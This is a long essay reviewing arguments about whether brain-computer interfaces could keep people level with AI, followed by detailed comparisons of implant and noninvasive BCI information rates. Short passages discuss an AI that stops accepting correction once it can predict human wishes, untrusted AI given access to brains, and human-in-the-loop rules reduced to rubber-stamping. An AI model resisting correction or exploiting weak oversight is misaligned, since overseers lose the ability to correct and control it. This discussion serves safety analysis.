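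Bostrom begins with the dangers of surgery, including infection, bleeding, electrodes that move and cognitive decline. In one study, patients with implants for Parkinson's disease did worse than a control group on verbal fluency, selective attention, colour naming and verbal memory. Someone with a severe disability might accept such risks, but a healthy person would want a very large benefit. Bostrom expects that benefit to be hard to find because healthy people can get most of what an implant offers through their eyes and hands. He points out that an implant that picked up inner speech would do roughly the same job as a microphone and speech-recognition software. Better technology could weaken this part of his case. Noninvasive BCIs already avoid surgery, but they would still have to work better than existing tools such as the microphone.

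His deeper objection is that more data would not make people think faster. To benefit from the data, they would need better machinery for making sense of it, and that machinery is almost the whole brain. Replacing it would take what he calls a "whole brain prosthesis", which is another name for human-level AI. Anyone who had such an AI could run it on an ordinary computer, without surgery.

Bostrom also explains why people could not just download ideas from one another. Computers share standard file formats, but each brain develops its own way of representing a concept, spread over large and overlapping groups of neurons. Language solves this by breaking thoughts into symbols that both people can read. An interface that replaced language would have to work out, in real time, which patterns in one brain mean the same as patterns in another. He suspects that this is as hard as building human-level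 AI, and that anyone who understood the brain well enough to do it could also build AI modelled on it. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise worry that half-understood brain formats might inspire AI researchers before biologists fully understood them.

Translation looks easier now that capable AI has arrived before capable BCIs. Engineers can use AI to interpret brain signals, as Conduit does when it turns them into text, without first needing a full theory of the brain. But this also confirms Bostrom's view that AI would come first. If people need advanced AI to build the interface, the interface cannot augment them before advanced AI exists.

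Bostrom takes two hopes for BCIs seriously. The first comes from an experiment on rats, in which an implant read signals in one part of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, and stimulated another part. The implant could distinguish two memories, "left lever" and "right lever", and it raised the rats' performance above normal by sending an especially clear version of the correct one. Bostrom asks whether this would work for many memories, whether it has hidden drawbacks, and whether it would help an animal that could use pen and paper. The second hope is that the brain would gradually learn to use signals from an implant, as a baby's brain learns to use its eyes. He replies that if the brain could do this, engineers could instead show the same signals to the eyes as a picture and let the brain learn from that.

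In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article for The Conversation from the same year, he wrote that enhancement would not let people "keep up with the machines", because computers have much higher limits than even enhanced brains. Machines would in fact overtake people sooner, he argued, since smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He still thought it would probably be better to have more capable people in charge of the transition.

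### Changing the race

People decide how fast to develop AI, although the arguments above all take its pace as given. In the formula above, the time gained is proportional to *d* but only to the logarithm of *k*. If AI doubled every two years instead of every four months, a tenfold improvement in people would gain them 80 months instead of 13. If AI kept doubling every four months, people would have to become a million times as capable to gain the same 80 months. Anyone who hopes that BCIs will keep people level with AI therefore has a strong reason to want AI progress to slow down.

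*We have to Upgrade* reaches a similar view because its author guesses that people will lose control of AI in about six years, while upgrading them would take about 15. One commenter, who had left a doctorate in neuroscience to work on AI safety, thinks that delaying the loss of control takes less effort than speeding up the upgrade. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt to AI research and say that enhancement is no substitute for one. Muehlhauser quotes Musk as saying that he spent years trying to convince people to slow down or regulate AI and that it "was futile". Musk may be right about the politics, but a failure to slow AI does not make a BCI any better at helping people keep up with it.

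Governments could also require a human in the loop, so that companies could not gain an advantage by removing people. This would answer the competition argument wherever the rule applied, though companies and countries outside it could still pull ahead. The rule would also need precise wording. *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes a typical definition, under which a process has a human in the loop if it keeps human input "at some level", and calls it practically meaningless because it is so vague. A company could meet that standard by paying someone to click "approve" all day. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes giving people and AI authority according to what each has shown it can do, while keeping people accountable. That is more sensible, but it would steadily reduce the human share of the work as AI improved.

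The other reply is that a BCI might change what people can convey, not only how fast. niplav's own list of possible benefits includes some that a keyboard doesn't offer. People might send each other a whole mental model instead of explaining it, hold about 11 items in mind instead of 7, or follow an AI's reasoning as it happens and notice when it starts to go wrong. After collecting the arguments, niplav still thought other approaches to AI safety were more promising, but raised a rough estimate of the value of BCI research by half.

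Shulman is sceptical that a BCI would help people explain themselves to AI. An AI that wanted to help would understand speech very well, and giving an untrusted AI access to people's brains would be dangerous. But he suggests that the leaders of the United States and China might use BCIs to verify that each was telling the truth about a treaty on AGI, which wouldn't require an AI to read anyone's mind. No existing device can do this reliably. If one could, the treaty could slow AI development without either leader having to think any faster.

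## The case for enhancement as a limited help

Enhancement could be useful even if people never match AI. On this middle view, people only have to become better researchers, judges or sources of data when it matters most. Its supporters disagree about what the help would be. Some want to make people smarter and don't much mind how, so they see BCIs as one option among several. Others want recordings of ordinary brains, which wouldn't require making anyone smarter.

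### Better decisions at the start

Shulman doesn't expect enhanced people to keep up with AI for long, but he thinks enhancement could help with alignment if it were widely used before AGI arrived. It would help by improving early decisions, such as how to align the first AGI.

A good decision keeps its value however fast AI improves afterwards, so this argument does not need the gains from enhancement to keep growing. If success depends on getting five early decisions right, a team with a 90% chance on each succeeds 59% of the time, and a team with a 95% chance succeeds 77% of the time. These figures are invented and hold only if the decisions are independent, but they show how a modest improvement in judgment could matter a lot.

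The difficulty is Shulman's condition, because he doubts that the methods on offer, especially BCIs, will achieve much before AGI. Much of the variation in people's abilities comes from early brain development, and an implant in an adult comes too late to change that. Enhancing only a few researchers would also make little difference if the leaders of the leading AI companies ignored them.

### Smarter researchers during a halt

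Yudkowsky and Soares would first stop AI development to gain the missing time. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they argue that alignment is probably solvable, but that people are not yet intelligent enough to be trusted when they believe they have solved it. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who regularly fooled themselves into thinking they were close to making gold. They hope that people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or John von Neumann would notice their own rationalisations. Such people would still make mistakes, but they wouldn't be systematically overconfident.

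Yudkowsky and Soares argue against asking an AI to solve the problem, because an AI able to do so would already be dangerous and nobody could check whether its solution was safe. Enhanced people would have the same basic brain structure and emotions as everyone else, but they might still try to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore start with visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and place them in a well-designed institution.

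They say the plan cannot run alongside AI development, because even a large number of enhanced researchers might need years or decades. They also call it very uncertain and only one of several options worth pursuing. Their optimism about enhancement comes from talking to biotechnology researchers, so it is weak evidence about BCIs.

The plan assumes that greater intelligence brings better judgment about one's own ideas. A commenter questions this on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a 2026 post by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA). (X-risk means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival.) The commenter points out that millions of people have an IQ above 145 but almost none of them work on the risks of AI, and infers that strategic competence has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. This isn't conclusive, since some of these people may have considered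 the risks and disagreed, but it suggests that raising IQ might not be enough.

### Brain recordings as training data

BCIs have a more obvious use in collecting data about what people value. Some AI safety researchers think that someone who spends half an hour answering questions would generate far more data with a BCI than with a keyboard alone. They think the data could also be better, since a model trained on how people think, as well as on what they write, might be less likely to learn concepts alien to humans.

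Developers could use the recordings to train a model to predict people's brain activity along with their sentences, to replace a rater's yes or no with a detailed reaction, or to narrow down which values explain a person's behaviour. Behaviour often has more than one explanation. For example, someone who skips dessert may dislike sugar, or may love it and be on a diet.

A yes-or-no rating of an answer carries at most one bit of information, and a score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits. Scores from 1 to 10 on 15 separate scales, such as how funny, exciting or disgusting the answer is, could carry up to 50 bits. Few people could look inward and give 15 scores for every answer, but their brains may still register the reactions.

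Developers would probably have to match the signals to feelings by asking people what they felt. Some of the structures involved in emotion also lie deep in the brain, where their activity is hard to record. Facial expressions, pupil size, heart rate or a finer rating scale might supply some of the same information more cheaply.

More data would not necessarily make AI safer, either. In some proposed designs, an AI accepts correction because it is unsure what people want. If it could predict their wishes accurately enough, it would no longer have that reason to accept correction.

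### Safer designs from neuroscience

Neuroscience might also help engineers design safer AI. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) assesses eight ways to do this. One is to fine-tune AI on brain data. Another is to build a "digital twin" of a sensory system, software that reproduces how the system responds to sights or sounds. Human perception copes well with unfamiliar or misleading inputs that can confuse AI. Researchers would study the twin to find out why, then build the same property into AI. A third is to study the inner workings of AI systems with the methods neuroscientists use on brains.

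People are an odd model for safe AI, given their wars and prejudices. Mineault and colleagues accept this and propose copying only selected features, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate. But they also say it is very difficult to predict which properties of the brain matter most for safety, which makes it hard to know what to copy.

The same knowledge could make AI more powerful, so Mineault and colleagues prefer methods that improve safety without greatly increasing capability. *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety for good or for ill?*, a 2026 post, describes a sequence from Michael Bain and Allan McCay in which no step favours safety: advanced neurotechnology will produce more data, the data will lead to better models of the brain, and AI researchers could then use those models.

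### Where BCIs rank

*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024) compares many ways of making people smarter. Benson-Tilsen wants there to be many people whose cognitive ability is seven standard deviations above average. By his figures, about one person in a trillion reaches that level, and the world has roughly eight billion people. He thinks steering the creation of AGI safely will require solving philosophical problems too hard for anyone alive today.

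Benson-Tilsen's post summarises the options in what he calls a "table of made-up numbers". He invented the figures to illustrate his views rather than estimating them from data, so only his ranking of the options and his reasons for it are worth weighing. For example, the table gives a gain of 2 to 20 standard deviations for linking two people's brains. When a commenter questioned this, he replied that he had no idea, and that this was why the range was so wide.

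He puts germline engineering (choosing or editing genes before birth) first, though the children would take decades to grow up. He dismisses BCIs, brain training and drugs meant to sharpen thinking as "weaksauce", or feeble. His main objection to BCIs is that programmers don't know what a computer should do with brain signals to make someone much better at creative, philosophical work.

He is more interested in connecting brain tissue to brain tissue, because neurons already organise themselves usefully. One version would link distant areas of a single brain. He guesses it would need more than a million connections to make a major difference, whereas current implants provide fewer than 10,000. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record, so using a hundred times as many would do serious damage. Linking two people might need only about a hundredth as many connections, which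 makes it worth trying soon, but he isn't sure it would make either of them much better at philosophy.

A commenter with more experience in the field thought Benson-Tilsen underrated BCIs. Experiments on people have mostly targeted movement and the senses, which scientists understand best but matter least to intelligence, so the modest results to date don't show what the technology could do. The commenter suggested using small AI models to stand in for patches of cortex, and enlarging only the 5% or so of the brain most relevant to a skill such as mathematics. Distant brain areas may also share fewer connections than Benson-Tilsen assumes. The commenter cited an estimate of about 6,200 nerve fibres between a typical pair of areas in the same hemisphere.

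That figure makes the hardware seem less daunting, but it covers only one pair of areas, and the cortex has many. It also doesn't show that an adult brain would learn to use the additions. Benson-Tilsen answered that he had never relied on the modest results. He still saw no compelling case that connecting a computer to a brain would make the brain much better at philosophy.

*Telepathy Is (Algorithmically) Easy*, a 2026 post, is far more hopeful about linking people. Its author argues that with suitable hardware, sharing thoughts would be the easiest way to amplify intelligence, though it might cause psychosis or damage people's sense of identity. The author gives ten linked people about a 30% chance of achieving a "pivotal act", meaning one that decisively reduces the danger from AI. But this estimate assumes that the hardware exists, and Benson-Tilsen considers the hardware the hardest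 part.

His ranking also depends on what he wants enhancement to achieve. Another commenter thought working memory, stored knowledge and calculation would be the easiest abilities to add, and critical thinking and philosophy much harder. A BCI that helped an engineer keep more of a program in mind while checking an AI's work could still be useful, even though it would do little for Benson-Tilsen's goal.

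### Faster AI as well

Enhanced people could also build dangerous AI sooner. *HIA and X-risk part 2* assumes that anyone could get enhancement, since limiting it to people with good intentions would raise serious ethical problems and probably wouldn't work. Benson-Tilsen considers why AI development might gain more than alignment. AI development is easier to divide among many people, its experiments quickly show what works, and its new ideas combine readily with old ones. Alignment researchers learn less from experiments because the worst problems may appear only in AI that does not yet exist. Regulation might gain least, because it depends on campaigners explaining the danger and politicians taking time to understand it, and cleverer researchers can't speed up either much.

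Even an equal speed-up of alignment research and AI development would not change which finishes first. If dangerous AI is 10 years away and a solution to alignment is 20 years away, doubling the pace of both shortens those times to 5 and 10 years, and the AI still arrives first. In this example, alignment research would have to speed up more than twice as much as AI development to finish first. During a halt, however, any speed-up in alignment research would shorten the wait, which gives Yudkowsky and Soares a good reason to insist on stopping AI first.

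In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen (writing as tsvibt, 2025) argues that enhancement would help overall. He uses the "reversal test", which involves considering whether a change in the opposite direction would be better. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly right, so more intelligence would probably help. His later post gives a counterargument. Laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, and might be less able to control dangerous technology after a sudden change.

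His better argument is that good outcomes require more understanding than bad ones, just as performing surgery takes far more knowledge than cutting someone with a knife. If safe AI also takes more understanding to build than dangerous AI, extra intelligence should help safety more. He adds that smarter AI developers might recognise the danger and stop, but concedes that very smart people can also talk themselves into false beliefs.

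These arguments are about helping people understand more, but a BCI might only help them work faster. In that case, it would help AI development more than alignment, because AI development has far more people and money.

### Whether the money would do more elsewhere

Money spent on enhancement could instead go to alignment research or to slowing AI down. In *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, one neurotechnologist replies that BCIs draw on mostly separate funding and expertise, so developing them takes little away from other work on AI safety. This is a good reply for investors who would never have paid for alignment research, but not for a charity deciding whether to fund enhancement or alignment research. The same neurotechnologist accepts that better BCIs may come too late.

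A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* hopes that profits will speed up BCIs without much help from donors. But BCI companies' most immediate customers are patients who need help moving or speaking, and devices for them don't have to improve reasoning. Donors who want to make people smarter would probably have to fund that work themselves.

Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* (2026) makes the case for donating. He agrees that a pause or slowdown in AI comes first, but argues that humanity will eventually need another solution. Even if AGI is more likely than not within 15 years, he thinks having that solution in 40 years instead of 50 would cut existential risk by "like a percentage point or something". This guess rests largely on genetic methods, so it gives little reason to fund BCIs.

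### What the three positions dispute

Much of the disagreement between supporters of a merge, sceptics and those who expect limited help comes down to six factual questions.

| Question | Supporters of a merge | Sceptics | Supporters of limited help |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much information do BCIs carry now? | Too little, but engineers can increase it enormously | Too little to beat eyes, ears and hands | Perhaps enough to record useful reactions |
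| Does the interface or the brain set the limit? | Mainly the interface | Mainly the brain | Mainly the brain, so improve thinking or collect better data |
| Is there enough time? | Yes, if BCIs arrive before AI gets too far ahead | No, because AI improves much faster | Only if enhancement comes before the key decisions or during a halt |
| Can neurotechnology improve thinking? | Yes, eventually by a great deal | Not enough to keep up with AI | Perhaps enough to improve research and judgment |
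| Is it safe enough for healthy people? | It will be, for billions of them | The risks of surgery outweigh the likely benefits | It may be for a few volunteers, or without surgery |
| Would it help people oversee AI? | Yes, by letting them follow and direct AI as it works | Not for long, because people would slow the work down | Perhaps, through better judgment or richer feedback |

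## How much information brain implants carry

Supporters and critics of a merge agree that BCIs now carry too little information. The shortfall depends on the task. The fastest implant users can move a cursor about as quickly as a healthy person with a mouse and type about as fast as people text, but they speak at less than half the normal speed. Most of these results come from one or two people each, and laboratories score them differently, so a higher figure doesn't always mean a better device.

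### Pointing

The grid task allows the most direct comparison with healthy people, because anyone with a mouse can do it. In 2017, the three participants in the study by Pandarinath and colleagues scored 3.7, 2.2 and 1.4 bits per second. The highest score was four times the previous record, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*.

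In January 2026 Neuralink said that several of its participants had passed 8 to 10 bits per second, the range able-bodied people usually reach with a mouse. One of them, Nick, got above 10 in his first week, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience*. Antipov's *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила* (2026) reports that the company's record had reached 11.32 by October.

Pointing is the only task on which an implant has matched a healthy hand, and the comparison is skewed in the implant's favour. Neuralink compares its best participants with typical mouse users, and some participants get an unusual amount of practice. One, a medical student, uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day. The computer also chooses each target, so the score leaves out the time people normally spend deciding where to click. The comparison also ignores the mouse user's other hand and keyboard.

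Such a score is hard to keep up because the signals from individual neurons drift, so a decoder that works well on Monday makes more mistakes later in the week. Antipov says Neuralink trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of its participants' recordings to find patterns that stay stable, and the model passes this steadier signal to the decoder. Some decoders then lasted for weeks instead of days, and some users needed ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day. Neuralink has also shown a mode in which the cursor jumps straight to the target the system predicts the user wants. This could save steering time, but the user would have to correct any wrong predictions.

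### Typing

Writing with a cursor is slow because the user has to steer it to every letter. In 2021, researchers at BrainGate, a long-running group of university trials, instead asked a paralysed person to imagine writing by hand. Software decoded the writing movements from the person's brain activity and produced text at 18 words per minute, according to Brown University (2023).

BrainGate's newer system works more like touch-typing. According to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis*, the screen shows a QWERTY keyboard on which each letter corresponds to a finger and a position (up, down or curled). Ten fingers with three positions each allow 30 keys. The user attempts the movement, the decoder infers the letter from activity in the motor cortex, and a language model corrects the result. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing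 with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026) identifies this as a 5-gram model, which estimates how likely a word is from the four before it.

Two people tried the system, one with ALS and one with a spinal cord injury. Calibrating it took as few as 30 sentences. The faster of the two reached 110 characters, or 22 words, per minute, with 1.6% of words wrong. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* calls this nearly as fast as the average person texts on a smartphone. Daniel Rubin, one of the researchers, compared the device to a musical instrument that has to be tuned every day.

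The faster typist, at 22 words per minute, was the person with the spinal cord injury, who can still speak. Freethink's *Paralyzed woman able to speak again, thanks to brain-avatar interface* puts average talking speed at 160 words per minute. At that speed, this person could dictate to a computer about seven times faster than they can type with the implant. For someone with ALS who has lost both speech and movement, 22 words per minute would be a great gain.

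Tesla North reports that Neuralink's participants have typed at up to 40 words per minute, also by imagining finger movements. Many people type no faster than that on an ordinary keyboard. An advanced typist, at ten keystrokes a second, types about 120 words per minute.

### Speaking

Most people can speak faster than they can type, so speech is the most promising thing to decode. The user tries to talk, electrodes record from brain areas that help control the mouth and throat, and software works out the words.

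The 2021 system built by David Moses and colleagues had a vocabulary of only 50 words. Two years later, Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford decoded the attempted speech of Pat Bennett, who has ALS. She had two small sensors in each of two speech areas of her brain, and after four months the system turned her attempts into text at 62 words per minute, more than three times the previous record for a BCI, according to Stanford Medicine's *An intracortical brain-computer interface is making the dream of restoring speech*. But with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, it got about 24% of words wrong. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, reached 78 words per minute with another participant, and Scientific American gives its median error rate as 25%.

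Accuracy improved sharply in 2024, when Nicholas Card and colleagues decoded up to 97% of words correctly, according to UC Davis' *Brain-Computer Interface Allows Man With ALS to ‘Speak’*. Their participant, Casey Harrell, also used the cursor decoder that Singer-Clark and colleagues described.

Harrell has since provided the best evidence of what an implant can do outside a laboratory. UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026) reports that he used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, without researchers present, and produced close to two million words at an average of 56 per minute. In controlled tests, the system got over 99% of words right. At home, he rated 92% of his sentences as accurate or mostly correct.

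These totals also show that people use an interface at full speed only a small part of the time. Two million words at 56 per minute take about 600 hours, less than a sixth of the time the system was in use. For the rest of the time, Harrell was presumably listening, reading, thinking or moving the cursor.

Neuralink announced a faster result in October 2026. One person with ALS reached 75 words per minute in the first week of use, with a 125,000-word vocabulary and 5.8% of words wrong, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026). That is nearly half of normal talking speed. Neuralink has not said whether the participant was choosing their own words or copying sentences from a screen, which is easier. The company's target is 140 words per minute.

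Mandarin is harder to decode because the same syllable means different things in different tones. In a Shanghai trial, surgeons gave a woman with ALS two implants with 512 channels in total, one in an area that carries signals for moving the mouth and the other in an area that carries signals for tone. Her speech had become so unclear that her husband could understand only about a fifth of it. Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026) reports that after she had trained for more than a month, the system turned her attempted speech into text at about 80 characters per minute, with over 95% of them correct. When she recited words silently, the rate rose to about 110 characters per minute, but accuracy fell to just above 90%.

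The silent result is much faster than BrainGate's, although both are about 110 characters per minute, because a Mandarin character is a whole syllable and sometimes a whole word, rather than a single letter as in English. At roughly one and a half characters per word, the woman produced about 50 words per minute when she tried to speak and about 70 in silence.

Text also leaves out things a voice conveys, such as emphasis and mood. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, now turn brain signals directly into sound with a delay of 10 milliseconds. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) reports that a reanalysis raised the share of one man's words that were intelligible to 94%, and that a trained singer with ALS sang a musical scale. Nobody has estimated how many bits per second tone of voice adds, but conveying it partly addresses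 Musk's complaint that words lose information.

### One sentence, several information rates

Converting these typing speeds into bits per second gives different results depending on how much information each character is assumed to carry. BrainGate's fastest typist produced 110 characters per minute, or 1.83 per second. If all 30 keys were equally likely, each character would carry log₂ 30, or 4.9, bits, for a rate of 9 bits per second. But English is predictable, and a reader who knows the preceding text learns only about one bit from each new letter, an estimate that goes back to Claude Shannon's guessing experiments around 1950. Using that estimate, the rate is about 2 bits per second.

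Both figures are valid. The first is how much information the keyboard could transmit if the user typed random letters, such as a password, while the second is how much a well-informed reader learns from ordinary prose. A third method assigns bits to each word instead of each letter, with more bits for rarer words, regardless of the rest of the sentence. Jayalath and colleagues use this method to calculate that a word of everyday spoken English carries 9.77 bits on average.

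The table applies all three methods to implants and to healthy people. It assumes five letters per word and no mistakes.

| Output | Words per minute | 30 equally likely keys (bits per second) | Words by frequency (bits per second) | English in context (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainGate handwriting, 2021 | 18 | 7.4 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| BrainGate typing, 2026 | 22 | 9.0 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
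| Neuralink typing, 2026 | 40 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| Harrell's speech at home, 2026 | 56 | 22.9 | 9.1 | 4.7 |
| Neuralink speech, 2026 | 75 | 30.7 | 12.2 | 6.3 |
| Advanced typist | 120 | 49.1 | 19.5 | 10.0 |
| Average talking speed | 160 | 65.4 | 26.1 | 13.3 |

In every column, a healthy speaker conveys information more than twice as fast as the fastest implant user. Figures should be compared only within a column. Neuralink's cursor record of 11.32 bits per second treats all targets as equally likely, so it belongs with the first set of rates, where speech reaches 65. Comparing it with the 13.3 for speech in the last column would make a cursor seem to convey information almost as fast as speech.

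The gap between the first and last columns is also roughly the part of the text a language model can supply. The system of Moses and colleagues recognised 47% of words presented on their own, but 74% of words in sentences with a language model's help. In an earlier Mandarin study by the company NeuroXess, accuracy was 61.5% from brain signals alone and 73.1% with a language model, according to Inside BCI. The model filled in what people were likely to be saying, without adding any information from the brain. As with Conduit's headband, this helps least when the message is unusual.

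### How much of what people want to say

Error rates usually ignore any word that a system doesn't know. Jayalath and colleagues correct for this with a measure called open-vocabulary mutual information. Mutual information is the amount by which seeing the output reduces uncertainty about what the user meant. The open-vocabulary version multiplies two quantities:

information per intended word = C × I

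Here, C is the chance that the word a person wants is in the system's vocabulary, and I is the average information the system conveys about words in that vocabulary. For the imaginary 50-word system described earlier, C is 0.05 and I is log₂ 50, which gives 0.28 bits.

Calculating C requires knowing what people want to say. Jayalath and colleagues use word frequencies from British film and television subtitles as a stand-in for everyday speech. A perfect system with every word in its vocabulary would convey 9.77 bits per word, so dividing a real system's score by 9.77 gives the share of the available information it conveys. They repeat the calculation for a core vocabulary of 36 words meant for people who use communication aids. All the systems below used a language model.

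| System | Vocabulary | Words correct | Share of everyday speech | Share of core vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moses, 2021 | 50 words | 74.4% | 4.7% | 30.7% |
| Willett, 2023 | 50 words | 90.9% | 6.4% | 40.4% |
| Willett, 2023 | 125,000 words | 76.2% | 72.0% | 76.2% |
| Card, 2024 | 125,000 words | 97.5% | 93.7% | 97.5% |

Most of the progress came from larger vocabularies. When Willett and colleagues expanded their system's vocabulary from 50 words to 125,000, it made far more mistakes but conveyed 11 times as much of everyday speech. Small vocabularies do much better on the core words because their designers chose them for patients' basic needs. A 50-word system limits a person who mainly wants to ask for water or a nurse much less than it limits someone who wants to discuss a computer program.

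The measure treats a missing word as a total loss, though people can often find another way to say the same thing. Jayalath and colleagues also keep Wolpaw's assumption that every wrong word is equally likely, because few studies publish their full pattern of errors. A real decoder is more likely to confuse words that sound alike.

The 93.7% figure is per word and does not account for speed, so it does not mean that speech implants have nearly caught up with speech. Card and colleagues' system conveyed 9.16 bits per word. At the 56 words per minute that Harrell later averaged at home, that comes to about 8.5 bits per second, a third of the 26 calculated for a healthy speaker by the same method. An error-free decoder would raise his rate only to 9.1, so nearly all the remaining difference on this measure is due to speed.

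### 200 bits per second from sheep

Paradromics, a Texas company that makes an implant called Connexus, advertises a far higher rate than any of these, at more than 200 bits per second. In *Think Fast*, the company says this is 10 to 20 times the rate in BrainGate's or Neuralink's trials. It also says the rate exceeds that of transcribed human speech, which it puts at about 40 bits per second. This is another figure for talking that fits none of the three methods above.

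The figure of 200 bits per second comes from an experiment on sheep. Paradromics implanted the device in the sheep's auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound, and played rapid sequences of tones at different pitches. Software then tried to identify each tone from the neurons' activity. The company calculated the mutual information between the tones it played and the tones the software identified. In *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second*, Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues report averages of 201.9 bits per second for one sheep and 230.1 for another, nine to ten months after surgery.

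In exploratory sessions, the information rate peaked when each tone lasted about 10 milliseconds. At 100 tones a second, 200 bits per second works out to two bits per tone, equivalent to distinguishing four pitches without error. The software didn't have to recognise each tone very accurately, because the tones came so quickly.

No person makes 100 deliberate choices a second, and the sheep did not make any. A loudspeaker supplied the information, and their ears delivered it to the cortex whether or not they were paying attention. Perkins and colleagues also chose conditions that suited the device. Neurons in the auditory cortex respond quickly, neighbouring ones respond most strongly to similar pitches, and the researchers matched the tones to the implant's location. These conditions are reasonable for an engineering test of how much the hardware can pick up when the brain does not limit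 the rate. The test does not measure how fast anyone could express an intention, so the comparison with Neuralink's cursor is between what one device can detect and what people can do with another.

Paradromics also used the tones to transmit text. It assigned five tones to each character, played a transcript to a sheep as a stream of sound, and recovered the words from the sheep's brain at about the speed of a skilled reader. The brain only relayed text that was already on a computer.

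The benchmark is more useful for studying delay, which bits per second don't measure. A decoder can often improve its accuracy by collecting more brain activity before it produces an output. At 200 bits per second, this wait accounted for 45 of the 56 milliseconds of delay. When Paradromics cut the total delay to 11 milliseconds, the rate fell to just over 100 bits per second. In the company's video-game demonstration, an extra 200 milliseconds made play clumsy and 500 made it impossible. Someone writing an email would hardly notice half a second, but in conversation it could be long enough for somebody else to start talking.

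Spare capacity could also make an implant more accurate or let it pick up other signals, such as the user's mood or awareness that the decoder has made a mistake. The sheep results suggest that this capacity depends on many channels, since the rate dropped when Perkins and colleagues randomly excluded some of the 421 channels from the analysis. They estimate that electrodes on the brain's surface would carry only about 10 bits per second and electrodes in a blood vessel about 1. Pointing seems to need fewer channels. Popular Science reports Musk's claim that Noland Arbaugh doubled the world record when only 10 to 15% of his implant was working, though it was unclear which record Musk meant.

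Paradromics has begun testing the device in people. In June 2026 surgeons implanted it in a Michigan woman in her sixties with a motor neuron disease, and by September she was choosing her own words and talking to her grandchildren by phone, according to Paradromics (2026). Her first free sentence, "Okay, I have a lot to say", came out without a mistake. The company's founder, Matt Angle, calls the implant "the world's most sophisticated conduit between human intention and AI". To judge that claim, her speed and error rate in open conversation will matter far more than the 200 bits per second measured in sheep.

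## How much information devices outside the skull carry

Few healthy people would have brain surgery just to communicate faster, so a merge for everyone probably depends on noninvasive BCIs. The fastest of them convey nearly 8 bits per second, not far below Neuralink's cursor record of 11.32. But they detect where the user is looking, which a camera can also do. Noninvasive devices designed to read words from the brain convey much less.

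### What the sensors detect

EEG electrodes on the scalp measure the voltages that large groups of neurons produce when they are active together. The skull conducts electricity poorly and blurs these voltages, so each electrode picks up a blend of activity from a wide area. According to Ming, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *High-Density EEG Enables the Fastest Visual Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the electrodes on a standard 64-channel cap sit about three centimetres apart, while a complete basic unit of the visual cortex covers about one square millimetre. Adding electrodes helps, but their readings overlap. In the team's 256-channel cap, readings from pairs of the 66 electrodes at the back of the head had an average correlation of 0.70, so those electrodes supplied far fewer than 66 independent signals.

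The same brain activity creates magnetic fields, which MEG detects. These pass through the skull with much less distortion, but they are extremely weak. Mantegna, Jayalath and colleagues (2026) recorded *LibriBrain100*, a large MEG dataset, with a scanner that has 306 superconducting sensors and stands in a magnetically shielded room. The scanner takes 1,000 readings a second, which is fast enough to follow speech, but people could not wear it in daily life.

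Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which show where neurons have recently been active. It locates activity well, but blood oxygen responds slowly, so every word heard over several seconds affects each image (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025, *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*). At average talking speed, five seconds of speech contains about 13 words.

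Functional ultrasound also tracks the blood. It sends pulses of sound into the brain and uses the echoes to map small changes in blood flow. The equipment can be much smaller than an fMRI scanner, but the skull absorbs and distorts the sound.

A slow signal can still carry a useful amount of information. If software could use one brain image every two seconds to tell 1,000 intentions apart, the device would convey about 5 bits per second. The user would have to hold each intention steady for those two seconds, so the device might suit choosing a picture better than dictating a sentence.

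### Choosing by looking

Ming and colleagues built a system that shows 40 squares on a screen, each flickering at its own rate between 8 and 15.8 times a second. Neurons at the back of the brain follow the rhythm of whichever square the user looks at, so software can identify the square from the EEG. Each square contains up to five small crosses. Looking at the top cross instead of the bottom one moves the flicker to a different part of the user's field of view, which changes the pattern of voltages across the scalp. With five crosses in each square, the screen offers 200 targets.

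Ten people tested the system live, each using the layout, of 80 to 160 targets, that suited them best. Each selection took 0.7 or 0.8 seconds, with half a second to find the next target and the rest to watch it flicker. They averaged 473 bits per minute, or 7.9 bits per second, and the best reached 9.2 bits per second. As in Neuralink's grid task, the computer showed them which target to choose.

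Ming and colleagues also report a theoretical peak of 61 bits per second, based on only 0.04 seconds of EEG per selection and excluding the time it takes to shift gaze. To reach it in practice, someone would have to look at 25 new targets a second. Each selection at the peak conveys about 2.4 bits (61 × 0.04). Including the half-second it takes to find the next target cuts the rate to about 4.5 bits per second, which is lower than the rate of the system people actually used.

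It is fair to compare such a system with an eye tracker, which uses a camera to work out where someone is looking. A tracker that identified one of 80 targets without error every 0.7 seconds would convey log₂ 80 ÷ 0.7, or 9.0 bits per second, without recording the brain. Ming and colleagues say that an earlier EEG system, which took 0.8 seconds per selection, was already close to the limit of how fast people can control their gaze. Engineers can still add targets, but doubling the number adds only one bit per selection.

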